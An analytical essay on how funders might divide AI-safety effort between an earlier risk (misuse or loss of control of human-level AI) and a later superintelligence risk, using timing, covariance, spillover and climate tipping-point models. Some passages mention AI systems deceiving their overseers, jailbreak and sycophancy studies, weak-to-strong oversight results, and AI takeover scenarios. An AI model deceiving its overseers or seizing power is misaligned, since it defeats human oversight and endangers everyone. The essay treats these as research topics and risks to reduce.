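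Older estimates tend to be longer. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimated the time between AI being able to automate 20 percent of AI research and being able to automate all of it. It gave about a 10 percent chance that this would take less than a year, 30 percent for less than three years and 70 percent for less than ten. These milestones differ from Lifland's, so the two sets of estimates don't strictly conflict, but a funder who relied on the older one would expect far more money later. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* expresses doubt about how much automated research will speed up capabilities, which gives some support to the longer estimates.

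Even if the interval were known, the number of units of work that fit into it would be uncertain. Gan estimates from the AI Futures Project's judgments that a month of safety research, at the 5 percent of computing power a company usually gives it, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At that rate, one halving takes eight months, and 18 months provide 2.2 units. If the company put all its computing power into safety, it would learn about 2.7 times as fast and could do 6.1 units in 18 months, but it would have to stop serving customers and developing stronger models. The three and six units in the table fall within this range. The rate is an estimate, however, and depends on Gan's assumptions that a strict safety regime would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent and that such a regime works like a 12-month pause.

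### Nearsightedness and growth

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explained in 2014 how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it. His main reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Somebody who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that a different part of AI mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more than research, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

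Ord gave three main reasons for acting early. Changing course is worth more the sooner it happens, because a movement that is training the wrong specialists will keep training them until somebody notices. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or running an organisation better, brings benefits for longer if it comes first. And some work produces more work later, as when an hour of recruiting brings in people who eventually contribute a hundred hours. He was less sure about a further reason, which he called serial depth. Some research requires a long series of steps that can't be sped up by adding people, so it may have to start early. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

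Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on setting the field's direction and expanding it, and leave research on specific risks until afterwards. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. That decade is now over. The AI Futures Project calculates that coding will be fully automated in mid-2027 if AI keeps advancing at three quarters of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. A recruiting drive that takes fifteen years to produce more work than went into it is now much less appealing.

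Nearsightedness still matters when the two risks come in sequence, but it affects work on the second more, because researchers can already study the systems that people might misuse, whereas the superintelligence of the second stage doesn't exist yet. Suppose an early unit spent on the second stage achieves only half of what it would achieve on a problem people understand, and three more units will come later. The first stage should then get 1.5 of the two early units instead of 1.14. If the early unit achieves only a tenth, as Ord thought plausible, both early units should go to the first stage if there are more than about 1.4 later units.

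A funder with an excellent opportunity for growth can spend more of the early money on misuse. Suppose that each early unit spent on recruiting and training produces two extra units during the interval, in addition to the three already expected. The best plan then puts 1.09 units on the first stage and 0.91 on growth, almost the same split as before, and survival rises from 91 to 93 percent. If each early unit produces ten later ones, the first stage should get more, about 1.5 units, because less than half a unit spent on growth is now enough to make the second stage fairly safe. If there is no interval, the recruits arrive too late and the money spent on growth is wasted.

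### Working on the danger that might come soon

Ord later added a note to his essay about a strong reason for early direct work that he had missed, and credited it to a colleague. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) develops the argument. We don't know when AI will arrive, and if it arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so one more researcher would make a larger difference than if it arrives late. People working now are also the only ones who can help if it arrives soon, while many others will be able to help if it arrives late.

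His simplest model multiplies three ratios. "Soon" means that roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and "later" means that it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later problem, is

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, and n is how well today's work fits it, which accounts for the nearsightedness Ord describes. The last ratio compares r, the total work each problem will have received by the time people need a solution. This ratio rests on the assumption that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, and it might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of the work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra year of work is therefore worth half as much when the total is twice as large.

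Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their median estimates were that AI was only 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, and that today's work fits the soon problem 1.5 times as well as the later one. They also expected the later problem to get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.3, so work on the soon problem came out about three times as valuable despite its low probability.

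Individual answers varied widely. Eight people answered about the probabilities, with ratios from 0.17 to 1.7, and the five answers about total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest answers to every question gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

A different assumption about growth also reverses the result. In Cotton-Barratt's other model, work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done, so raising today's total by 1 percent keeps it 1 percent higher until the solution is needed. The later problem's larger eventual total is then no disadvantage, because the extra work grows in proportion. Apart from the probabilities, only the amount of work each problem has had so far matters. The median answer was that the later problem had received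 three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude and, less firmly, that people should probably do more for the soon case.

His analysis treats soon and later as alternatives, since the world gets its first human-level AI only once. Adapting the formula to successive risks requires three changes. First, the world is certain to face the first stage and has a 90 percent chance of reaching the second, so the ratio of probabilities rises from 0.22 to 1.11. (In the full version of the model, p is the overall probability of facing a problem, which already allows for the chance of dying first.) Second, preventing the first catastrophe is worth only half as much as preventing the second,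 because the second stage is still to come. Third, the first risk is a fifth of the size of the second, so if doubling the work removes the same fraction of either risk, doubling it on the first removes only a fifth as much risk.

Multiplying these gives 1.11 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one ninth, the same factor of nine that came from comparing the odds of catastrophe. With the institute's medians for the other ratios, the direct model favours the first stage by 1.7 to 1 and the growth model favours the second by 3 to 1. The two models still favour different stages, but the case for the earlier problem is now weaker in both. The direct model now favours the first stage only if the second receives more than six times as much work as the first. That was easy to imagine when the two problems were decades apart, but it is much harder with an interval of 18 months.

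The base case favors the first stage more than Cotton-Barratt's assumption does because it uses a different returns curve. In the base case, each unit of work halves the hazard, so three units added later reduce the value of an extra second-stage unit to an eighth. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, those three units would reduce the value to an eighth only if they multiplied the total work by eight.

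### How fast to spend an endowment

Unspent money can earn interest, which gives funders a reason to wait that individual researchers don't have. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, by Dickens, presents a simple model of this choice, in which donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research. If they have funded enough research by the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, humanity survives and they can spend what is left on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough.

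With a median arrival date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3 percent of capital a year. With a median a decade away, the peak is 5 percent, and with a median a century away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years. The result depends on the value assigned to leftover capital. In an earlier draft that counted only survival, donors spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes everything at once. A commenter asked about people instead of money, since researchers' time cannot be saved for later. Dickens replied that training and recruiting are the equivalent of investment. In one example with a 20 percent return on recruiting and a 2050 median, the best plan was only to build capacity until 2050. That plan would be disastrous if a smaller risk came in 2035, but the model cannot represent this because it includes only one possible extinction.

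*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more detailed model and reaches a more urgent conclusion. In its model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety, about $4 billion at the start. Each year the funder chooses how much to spend on research, which builds the ability to make AI safe given full control over it, and how much to spend on influence over the companies and governments that develop it. Research progress and influence both accumulate. Doubling a year's research spending yields only 1.23 times as much progress, and influence gets more expensive as other people compete for it.

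Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer average that chance over all the years in which AI might arrive, subtract a little for other disasters, and search numerically for the spending schedule that maximizes the average.

Under the best schedules, annual spending until 2030 was between 5 and 35 percent of the money, compared with at most 3 percent in practice. The best rate depended on when AI was likely to arrive and how hard it would be to make safe.

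| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

On the hard problem, an extra ten years makes a very large difference. A funder near the bottom of the S-shaped curve gains little from spending now, and may do better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part. If AI will probably arrive by 2030, there isn't time to save that much.

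These percentages are uncertain. The model needs around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each of his own for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he replaced single guesses with ranges, the constant rate that did well across all of them was lower, between 4 and 6 percent a year. When he allowed the rate to change once, the best schedule was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. The model also leaves out most research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, and assumes the funder cannot influence the arrival date.

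A more serious problem for a funder facing two risks is that the model accounts for disasters before the one it studies only through a discount rate of 2 percent a year, which makes success worth less the later it comes. The first risk would have to be included in that rate too. A 10 percent risk spread over 18 months is equivalent to about 7 percent a year, above the highest rate that Cook and Corlouer thought likely, and a higher discount rate makes it better to spend sooner. But spending sooner is the only way the model's funder can respond to the first risk, while a real funder can also pay to reduce it, which is the choice that matters most here.

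The model does contain something like an interval. In one version, the funder learns from a "fire alarm" that AI is half a year away. Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder could spend only a tenth of its money in time, because assets are slow to sell, people would doubt the alarm, and the most useful research might be possible only inside a closely guarded company. They also expect money to matter much less by then, when doubling research spending would add only about 3.5 percent to progress. Even so, the alarm improved the funder's prospects by 36 percent. In the terms of the base case, a six-month interval may be valuable even if it provides very little later money.

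Money expected later can also disappear. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated the wealth of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, at $32.3 billion. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. A funder who thinks it equally likely that three more units will arrive later or that none will should spend only about a tenth of a unit on the first stage. If the three units were certain, the best amount would be 1.14.

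Some early spending on the second stage also holds its value better than the rest. Cook and Corlouer guess that research loses about 3 percent of its value a year as AI changes, and influence about 25 percent. Over 18 months, research would lose only 4 percent and influence nearly a third. If these guesses are right, early money for the second stage should go to research before lobbying, and funders can leave more of the lobbying to the interval.

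### Research early enough to protect against both

Recent debate has moved from money to when the research should be done. The AI Futures Project holds that a month is worth more late in the takeoff than near the beginning, partly because more capable AI can help with the work. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive, and adds that its findings have less time to go out of date. But waiting leaves people unprotected against the earlier hazards, and later research cannot undo a catastrophe.

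In Gan's model, safety research reduces every hazard that comes after it, so delaying the research loses some of its benefit. At full speed, the cumulative hazard is 0.347 in the lower half of the capability range and 1.040 in the upper half. A unit of work done at the start cuts both by half, removing 0.693 in total. A unit done between the two periods reduces only the later hazard, removing 0.520. Matching the early unit would take about 1.6 units of later work, so waiting is better only if researchers will be at least 60 percent more productive by then.

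That comparison favours early work because it assumes that the same research protects against both dangers. A method for keeping AI systems from sabotaging their developers might protect against both if the first danger is losing control of human-level systems. But if the first danger is misuse, such as a general using AI to seize power, the method may do nothing to stop him and could even give him a more obedient tool.

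## Correct for dependence between the two risks

The calculations so far have treated the two risks as independent, which they probably aren't. An unknown common cause, such as how hard alignment is, may make both stages safe or both dangerous. Work on one stage may help with the other. Success at the first stage may make the second more dangerous, and a failure at the first that the world survives may change how well people prepare for the second. These effects don't all favour the same stage, so a funder has no reason to move money either way just because the risks are connected.

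### Shared difficulty

If alignment is hard, developers are more likely to lose control of human-level systems, and superintelligence will be more dangerous too. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 2 percent at the human-level stage and 20 percent at the superintelligence stage. If it is hard, the risks are 18 and 80 percent. The average risks are still 10 and 50 percent, as in the base case, but the chance of surviving both stages rises from 45 to about 47 percent. Here is what happens to 100 such worlds.

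| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fail at the first stage | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Reach the second stage | 49 | 41 | 90 |
| Fail at the second stage | 9.8 | 32.8 | 42.6 |
| Survive both | 39.2 | 8.2 | 47.4 |

The general rule is that expected survival equals the product of the average survival probabilities plus their covariance:

E[s1 × s2] = E[s1] × E[s2] + Cov(s1, s2).

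The covariance is positive when a high chance of surviving one stage tends to come with a high chance of surviving the other. In this example, the first survival probability is always 0.08 above or below its average, and the second is always 0.30 above or below its average in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024. Adding this to 0.45 gives 0.474.

Shared difficulty makes survival more likely overall, but it makes first-stage work less valuable. Nine of the ten worlds that fail at the first stage are hard. If all ten were rescued, only 2.6 would get through the second stage, so removing the first risk raises survival by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5 when the risks were independent. Removing the second risk raises it by 42.6 points. By this measure, the second risk is 16 times as important as the first, up from nine times under independence.

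Reaching the second stage is also slight evidence that a world is easy. Easy worlds make up 49 of the 90 that get there, which lowers the second risk from 50 to 47.3 percent. An estimate of the second risk may already allow for this. If the 50 percent estimate describes only worlds that reach the second stage, overall survival is exactly 45 percent, and adding the covariance would count the same evidence twice. Even then, the worlds that a funder rescues at the first stage would be harder than average, so first-stage work would be worth less than the independent calculation suggests.

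The common cause may also push the two risks in opposite directions. An AI system that follows instructions well is more useful to a general planning a coup, but less likely to seize power itself. If misuse comes first and takeover second, the worlds with the lower first risk may therefore have the higher second risk. Pairing 2 percent with 80 and 18 percent with 20 lowers overall survival to 42.6 percent. Removing the first risk then adds 7.4 percentage points to survival, while removing the second adds 47.4, or 6.4 times as much. Surviving the first stage also raises the estimate of the second risk, to 52.7 percent. But a race between companies or an incompetent government would presumably make both misuse and takeover more likely, so even the sign of the covariance is unclear for this sequence.

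These ratios compare removing each risk entirely. For the first small slice of a budget, before correcting for dependence, the first stage deserved priority if effort there was at least 6.6 times as effective as effort on the second. That threshold becomes 9.1 times with easy and hard worlds, or 3.4 times under the opposite pairing.

With a larger budget, the best division depends less on how the two risks are paired. For four units, it gives the first stage 0.46 of a unit under either pairing, instead of 0.64, so the covariance can't be responsible for the difference. Four units remove most of the danger in every world, and after that only the average hazards matter. The average at the second stage is 0.92 rather than 0.69, because a world with an 80 percent risk has a hazard of 1.61. A funder who kept to 0.64 would lose about a tenth of a percentage point.

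### How much spillover would justify working on the first stage

*Spillover* is the share of effort on one stage that also lowers the hazard of the other. If spillover from the first stage is 40 percent, each unit of effort there also lowers the second-stage hazard as much as 0.4 units of direct effort would.

Take the base-case hazards of 0.105 and 0.693 again. If a share c of a small amount of first-stage work carries over, it beats second-stage work when

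0.105 + 0.693c > 0.693,

which requires c to be above about 0.85. (For a whole unit, 80 percent is enough.) That is a demanding condition. Many people justify work on current systems by saying that it will also help with superintelligence, but for a funder with no interval ahead, some help isn't enough. Nearly all of the work has to carry over.

The requirement is even higher if second-stage work also makes the first stage safer, which could happen if a method designed for superintelligence also worked on weaker systems. If the same share carries over in both directions, second-stage work remains more valuable no matter how large that share is.

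The condition is easier to meet when the second risk is smaller, when other people have already worked on the second stage, or when some of the money arrives later. If the second risk is 15 percent instead of 50, the required share falls to about 35 percent. If others have already put one unit of work into the second stage, the required share is 70 percent, and after two units it is 39 percent. In the earlier example with two early units and three later ones, the best plan without spillover put 1.14 early units on the first stage. If half of the first-stage work carries over, both early units should go there, and overall survival rises from 91 to 93 percent.

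So whether there is an interval matters here too. A spillover of 50 percent moves only about 0.2 of the two early units to the first stage if there is no interval, but almost a whole unit if there is an interval with three later units.

### How knowledge fades as AI improves

Gan models the loss of early safety knowledge as a function of how far AI has advanced since researchers acquired it. If S is the stock of knowledge and F the level of capability, then

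dS/dt = (new knowledge per month) − d × (dF/dt) × S.

The parameter d sets how fast knowledge loses value as capability grows. After a capability gain of ΔF, knowledge keeps a share e^(−d × ΔF) of its value. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, so if d is ln 2, half of what researchers know at the start is still useful at the end.

In this model, adding ln 2 to knowledge (S) halves the hazard, as one unit of effort does. If only half of that knowledge survives, it cuts the later hazard by 29 percent instead of 50. In Gan's scenario, losing half the knowledge during the takeoff reduces the benefit of a year's pause at the start from 60 percentage points to 44.

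In Gan's version, research loses value only as capability rises, so it loses none in a year when capability stands still. Cook and Corlouer's guess that research loses 3 percent of its value a year would apply to that year too. Gan's version seems more useful for a funder dividing money between two stages, because the gap between the stages is a gap in capability. If half the knowledge fades over the full range of capability, a first-stage method keeps 85 percent of its value only while capability rises by less than a quarter of that range. Beyond that, spillover alone does not justify the work in the base case.

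Gan chose one half as an example to test the model, not as an estimate. The formula also assumes that methods lose effectiveness gradually, but a method could work unchanged up to some level of capability and then fail completely, perhaps when a system becomes able to recognise and deceive its overseers.

### Whether safety methods work on stronger models

Researchers can at least test whether a method that works on a small model still works on a larger one. The most encouraging results come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. The agents proposed training methods and tested each on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose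 count is a rough measure of its size). A method counted as a failure if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The researchers then applied the best methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted for all ten behaviours. It also mostly persisted in simulated adversarial conversations of up to five turns. But when the agents optimised for a single test instead of several, the result did not generalise. Whether an improvement carries over seems to depend on how varied the original tests were, which a funder can ask about before paying for the work.

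Similar agents also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that they closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score within 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This is weaker evidence of carry-over because the agents searched for new methods on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues also caution that the result covers only the ten behaviours and does not directly apply to overall alignment.

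Wen, Qiu and colleagues had less success in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, which imitates the problem of people supervising a superintelligence. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. One method scored 0.78 with a pair of small models, while the best result two of the researchers had achieved by hand was 0.23. When they tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance.

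Wen and colleagues don't think they found a fundamental limit. They suspect they questioned the larger model badly, since they only asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first. Their agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents had used to develop them. A different method from the same project improved results in mathematics but worsened them in coding. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* concludes that some generalisation is possible but not guaranteed.

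*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between a model's size and its safety, though larger models were more vulnerable to attack in most openly available model families. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models of different sizes within the same families and attributes most of the differences in safety to how developers aligned them, although very small models may be unable to learn complicated safety rules.

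*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests how much the choice of method can matter. It compares ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the safer of two answers, with a version that presents the examples in stages. At 1.7 billion parameters, the staged version reduced harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of request by only 1.6 percentage points more than the ordinary one. The difference was 13 points at 4 billion parameters and 29 at 8 billion, because the ordinary method became much less safe as the models grew while the staged one stayed about the same. Tests on the smallest model alone would have given almost no reason to prefer the staged version. Each model was trained only once, so the exact figures could easily change.

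Some safety features may transfer directly between models. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) extracts a pattern of internal activity associated with safe answers from a model with 14 billion parameters and adds it to one with 32 billion, and vice versa, which made both models safer. But the technique requires the two models to have the same internal dimensions, and only this pair did. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) investigates a more flexible approach, in which a small model that learned safety early in its training teaches a larger one. According to the paper, ordinary later training can also accidentally undo safety that developers added at the end of training, so even the same model may not keep its protection.

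Human or AI supervision of stronger systems is a harder test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that a weaker overseer facing a much stronger system succeeds about 52 percent of the time in a debate but 9 to 14 percent of the time in three other games. These rates fall as the gap in capability widens.

None of these experiments measures the spillover share a funder needs. They count bad answers on tests, not catastrophes, and no reused method is reported to have kept its benefit across even a fivefold increase in model size. Superintelligence would presumably be a much bigger change. The results do make both extremes hard to defend. Assuming that 85 percent of first-stage work carries over looks optimistic after the failure at production scale, but assuming that none does is hard to reconcile with all ten methods surviving a move to larger models.

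### When success makes the second stage more dangerous

Spillover can also be negative. In the base case, halving the first hazard lowers the total hazard by 0.053, and a 7.6 percent increase in the second hazard would cancel that by raising the second risk from 50 to 52.6 percent. Nobody can estimate a risk of this kind to within 2.6 percentage points, so a funder cannot tell whether first-stage work raises the second risk enough to outweigh its direct benefit. An equal decrease in the second hazard would double the value of the work, and a funder could not detect that either.

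In the usual example, loss of control is the first risk and conflict between the owners of obedient AI is the second. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the worst owner is likely to attack first, because decent people hesitate to order mass destruction and someone with selfish plans for the future may not. Owners would also have a reason to resist any later attempt to make their AI answer to everybody, because they would lose power.

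Much of this argument concerns a stage we reach only if alignment works, and the product of survival probabilities already accounts for that. Alignment work raises the second hazard only if it makes matters worse in worlds where humans would have kept control anyway. It might do so by making obedient AI cheaper, so that more people have it. If the hazard is proportional to the number of owners, going from 13 owners to 14 would be enough to cancel the benefit of halving the first hazard.

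A commenter on the essay objected that if the first attacker can win so decisively, the first group to control such a system can also stop everyone else from building one, so the systems need never spread. The essay's author replied that this may be possible but bloody, so responsible people would put it off until somebody worse did it. After the discussion, the author thought that a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments might coexist for a time, though not indefinitely, and hoped that the first people to see the danger would agree to a worldwide moratorium. That hope seems fragile, but who will hold the results of alignment work still matters to a funder, because the work is less likely to backfire if a few accountable owners hold them than if everyone does.

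Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues more broadly against treating alignment as the main goal. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence gives whoever or whatever wields it, including the power to discover cheap ways of killing most of humanity. Alignment does not remove that power, and other people can undo the alignment. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost a few hundred dollars.

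Nielsen also argues that alignment speeds up AI development by making it more profitable. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the technique for safety, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start a well-funded race towards superintelligence.

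Faster growth can cancel a safety gain by shortening the interval between the two risks. With three later units of work in the base case, halving the first hazard would have no net benefit if it also reduced later work by 0.69 of a unit. At two units a year, that is a loss of about four months from the interval. Gan's comparison of when to pause doesn't account for safety research speeding up capabilities, so it doesn't show whether a loss of that size is likely.

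The most obvious reply is that the world still has to survive the first stage. Nielsen accepts that controlling AI may help, but objects to treating control as the same as making AI safe. He also acknowledges that people in 5000 BC would have expected disaster if told how much destructive power individuals would one day have, and would have underestimated how much laws and governments would improve. But he doubts that institutions will improve fast enough this time.

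Another reply draws on Nielsen's description of alignment as safety that the market supplies. If companies will pay for obedient models because customers want them, a charitable foundation that funds the same work will do little good or harm. Its money would do more on problems that companies have no reason to solve, which is close to Nielsen's advice to strengthen governance and defences outside the companies. This reply is more convincing for techniques that make a product more pleasant to use than for research on failures that customers never see.

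How much these arguments should worry a funder depends on the sizes of the risks. A funder who puts the risk of loss of control at 50 percent and the risk of the later conflict at only 10 percent can be much less concerned. Halving the first risk would still be worthwhile unless it raised the later one from 10 percent to more than 36 percent.

False confidence is the remaining danger. Nielsen thinks people who warn about extinction will keep seeming wrong for some time, because AI will bring enormous benefits and institutions will cope with many of its early problems. If donors relaxed after a successful first stage and withheld 0.69 units of the three planned for later, just under a quarter, they would cancel the benefit of having halved the first hazard. In the example of the easy and hard worlds, survival alone lowers the second risk by only 2.7 percentage points, which justifies little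 relaxation.

### Near misses

How the world survived the first stage is better evidence about the second risk than survival alone. A *near miss* here is a serious failure that leaves humanity able to go on, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. Suppose that for every world that fails at the first stage, three others have a near miss, so that near misses occur in 6 percent of easy worlds and 54 percent of hard ones. After a near miss, the world is 90 percent likely to be hard, and the estimated second risk rises to 74 percent. If the world survives the first stage without a near miss, the estimate falls to 34 percent.

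A near miss may also change what people do. If it frightened governments into precautions that halved the second hazard, the risk would fall from 74 percent to about 51 percent. Even a response that good would only return the risk to roughly what people had estimated before the near miss.

The hope that people respond has historical support. Nielsen says that societies usually allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear, as countries did with the ozone hole and the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks this has worked for thousands of technologies. But it requires dangers to grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and he doubts that the danger from superintelligence will. People also don't always become more cautious after an accident. Investors still rely on trading algorithms, even though automated trading contributed to the flash crash of 2010, when markets lost more than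 a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. A near miss could also leave behind a weakened government, a ruined economy or a war.

People sometimes act before any accident has happened. Scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image copies of ordinary biological molecules, publicly abandoned the work when they realised that immune systems might not recognise the bacteria.

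Which first-stage projects are worth funding depends partly on whether near misses help or harm. To isolate this effect, this example ignores shared difficulty. Of 100 worlds in the base case, 10 fail at the first stage, 30 have a near miss and 60 pass quietly. A project that prevents every kind of first-stage failure turns all 100 into quiet worlds, half of which survive the second stage. The table compares this with no intervention.

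| Effect of a near miss on the second hazard | Survival with no project | Survival if the project prevents all failures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 51.2% | 50% | −1.2 points |
| None | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
| Raises it by half | 40.6% | 50% | 9.4 points |

If people learn enough from near misses to halve the later hazard, preventing all of them lowers survival by more than preventing the 10 catastrophes raises it. This doesn't justify letting attacks happen, because the calculation leaves out the million people who die in an attack, and nobody has measured how much people would learn from a near miss. The result does suggest favouring projects that contain failures over projects that hide them. A plan that turned the 10 catastrophes into near misses would raise survival by 7.1 points if near misses halve the later hazard, and by 3.5 points even if they raise it by half. Reporting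 near misses may provide some of the warning without the damage, provided people outside the company learn what went wrong.

### What models of climate tipping points find

Climate economists have modelled a similar chain of dangers in more detail. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate changes irreversibly, and crossing one can make crossing others more likely. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) models five tipping points, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. In the model, the yearly chance of crossing each remaining tipping point depends on the temperature and on which others have already been crossed.

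The main result is the social cost of carbon, the total future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. It indicates how much it is worth paying to avoid that tonne. The cost is $15 in the model without tipping points and $116 with all five. Part of the increase comes from a different assumption about people's attitudes to risk and to consuming now or later, which alone raises the cost to $36. Under the best policy, emissions stop by 2050, and the chance of crossing any tipping point by 2100 falls from 46 percent to 11 percent.

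Interactions between tipping points add only $7 to the cost, raising it from $109 to $116. Acting before the first threshold is worthwhile mainly because each tipping point is bad in itself.

The interactions matter much more once one system has tipped. The incentive to cut emissions usually falls, because nobody can prevent that damage any longer. But if Greenland tips first, the social cost of carbon jumps, because the melting makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the most damaging event in the model, much more likely. If the circulation collapses first, the social cost of carbon is lower than after any other first event, though still above $110. How people should respond to a first failure therefore depends on whether it makes a worse one more likely or only causes damage they can no longer prevent.

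Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, reach a similar conclusion with three tipping points. The first makes temperature more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the second weakens the forests and oceans that absorb it, and the third makes damage rise faster with temperature. Together they roughly double the best carbon tax for 2015, from $5.70 to $11 a tonne. This is only 5 percent more than the sum of the separate effects, but the difference grows to 30 percent by 2050. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), finds that delaying the best policy until mid-century costs almost 150 percent more with the tipping points than without them.

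The draft also estimates the cost of ignoring a warning. A government that keeps to a moderate climate policy until the climate crosses its first threshold, and then responds as well as possible, ends up $2.7 trillion worse off than under the best policy. If it waits until after the second threshold to respond, it ends up $3.9 trillion worse off.

The comparison with AI has limits. Crossing a climate threshold is a loss that the world survives, and in the model of Cai and colleagues, even crossing all five eventually reduces world output by 38 percent. The closest AI equivalent is a near miss, not success at the first stage. Cutting emissions also makes every tipping point less likely, so spillover is complete and climate policymakers hardly face the problem of dividing effort between dangers.

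Even the climate numbers depend on judgment. Cai and colleagues took the interactions in their model from a survey of experts, and they call its damage estimates the most debatable part. According to a later review, *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, most earlier economic work ignored tipping points or greatly simplified them. Interactions may also be weaker than people fear. The Ecologist's *Cascading climate tipping points 'likely'* reports a physical study in which tipping in the Amazon and the permafrost did not necessarily trigger the rest. There is no comparable survey for AI of how one catastrophe would change the chance of another, so a funder who applies the climate finding that interactions add little is making an assumption nobody has checked.

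In the climate models, each safe step also makes the next one more dangerous, whereas in the easy and hard worlds a safe first stage made the second look less dangerous. Lemoine and Traeger assume that each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 7.8 degrees of warming. If warming reaches 1 degree without crossing a given threshold, the chance of crossing it in the next degree is about 15 percent. If warming reaches 5 degrees without crossing it, that chance is about 36 percent, because the threshold must lie in the smaller range that remains. Nobody knows whether AI is more like the climate models or the easy and hard worlds.

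## Decide what to hold back until more is known

Between the two stages, funders may learn things they don't know today, such as which alignment methods will work on much stronger systems. A funder can therefore hold back some early money as a *reserve* and decide later how to use it. This differs from waiting for other people to provide money later, because the funder already has the reserve and could spend it now.

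### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much learning something before making a choice improves the expected outcome. If every possible answer would lead to the same choice, the information has no value for that decision.

Suppose a funder has two units of effort for the second stage of the base case and can divide them between two approaches to alignment. Exactly one approach will work, and the funder has no idea which. (These numbers are also illustrative, and the arithmetic is the author's own.) The best plan is to put one unit on each. Only one unit then does any good, so the hazard falls from 0.693 to 0.347, and a world that reaches the second stage has a 71 percent chance of passing it. A funder who knew which approach works would put both units on it, which would lower the hazard to 0.173 and raise the chance to 84 percent.

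Knowing the answer is therefore worth 13 percentage points. It would be worth spending up to one unit, half the budget, to find out, because one unit on the right approach achieves as much as two units split between the two approaches.

Unreliable evidence helps much less. If a study picks the right approach 80 percent of the time, the funder should put both units into the approach the study picks, which gives a 77 percent chance of passing and about half the benefit of certainty. If the study is right only 60 percent of the time, the funder should put roughly three quarters of the money into that approach and a quarter into the other, and the gain is less than one percentage point.

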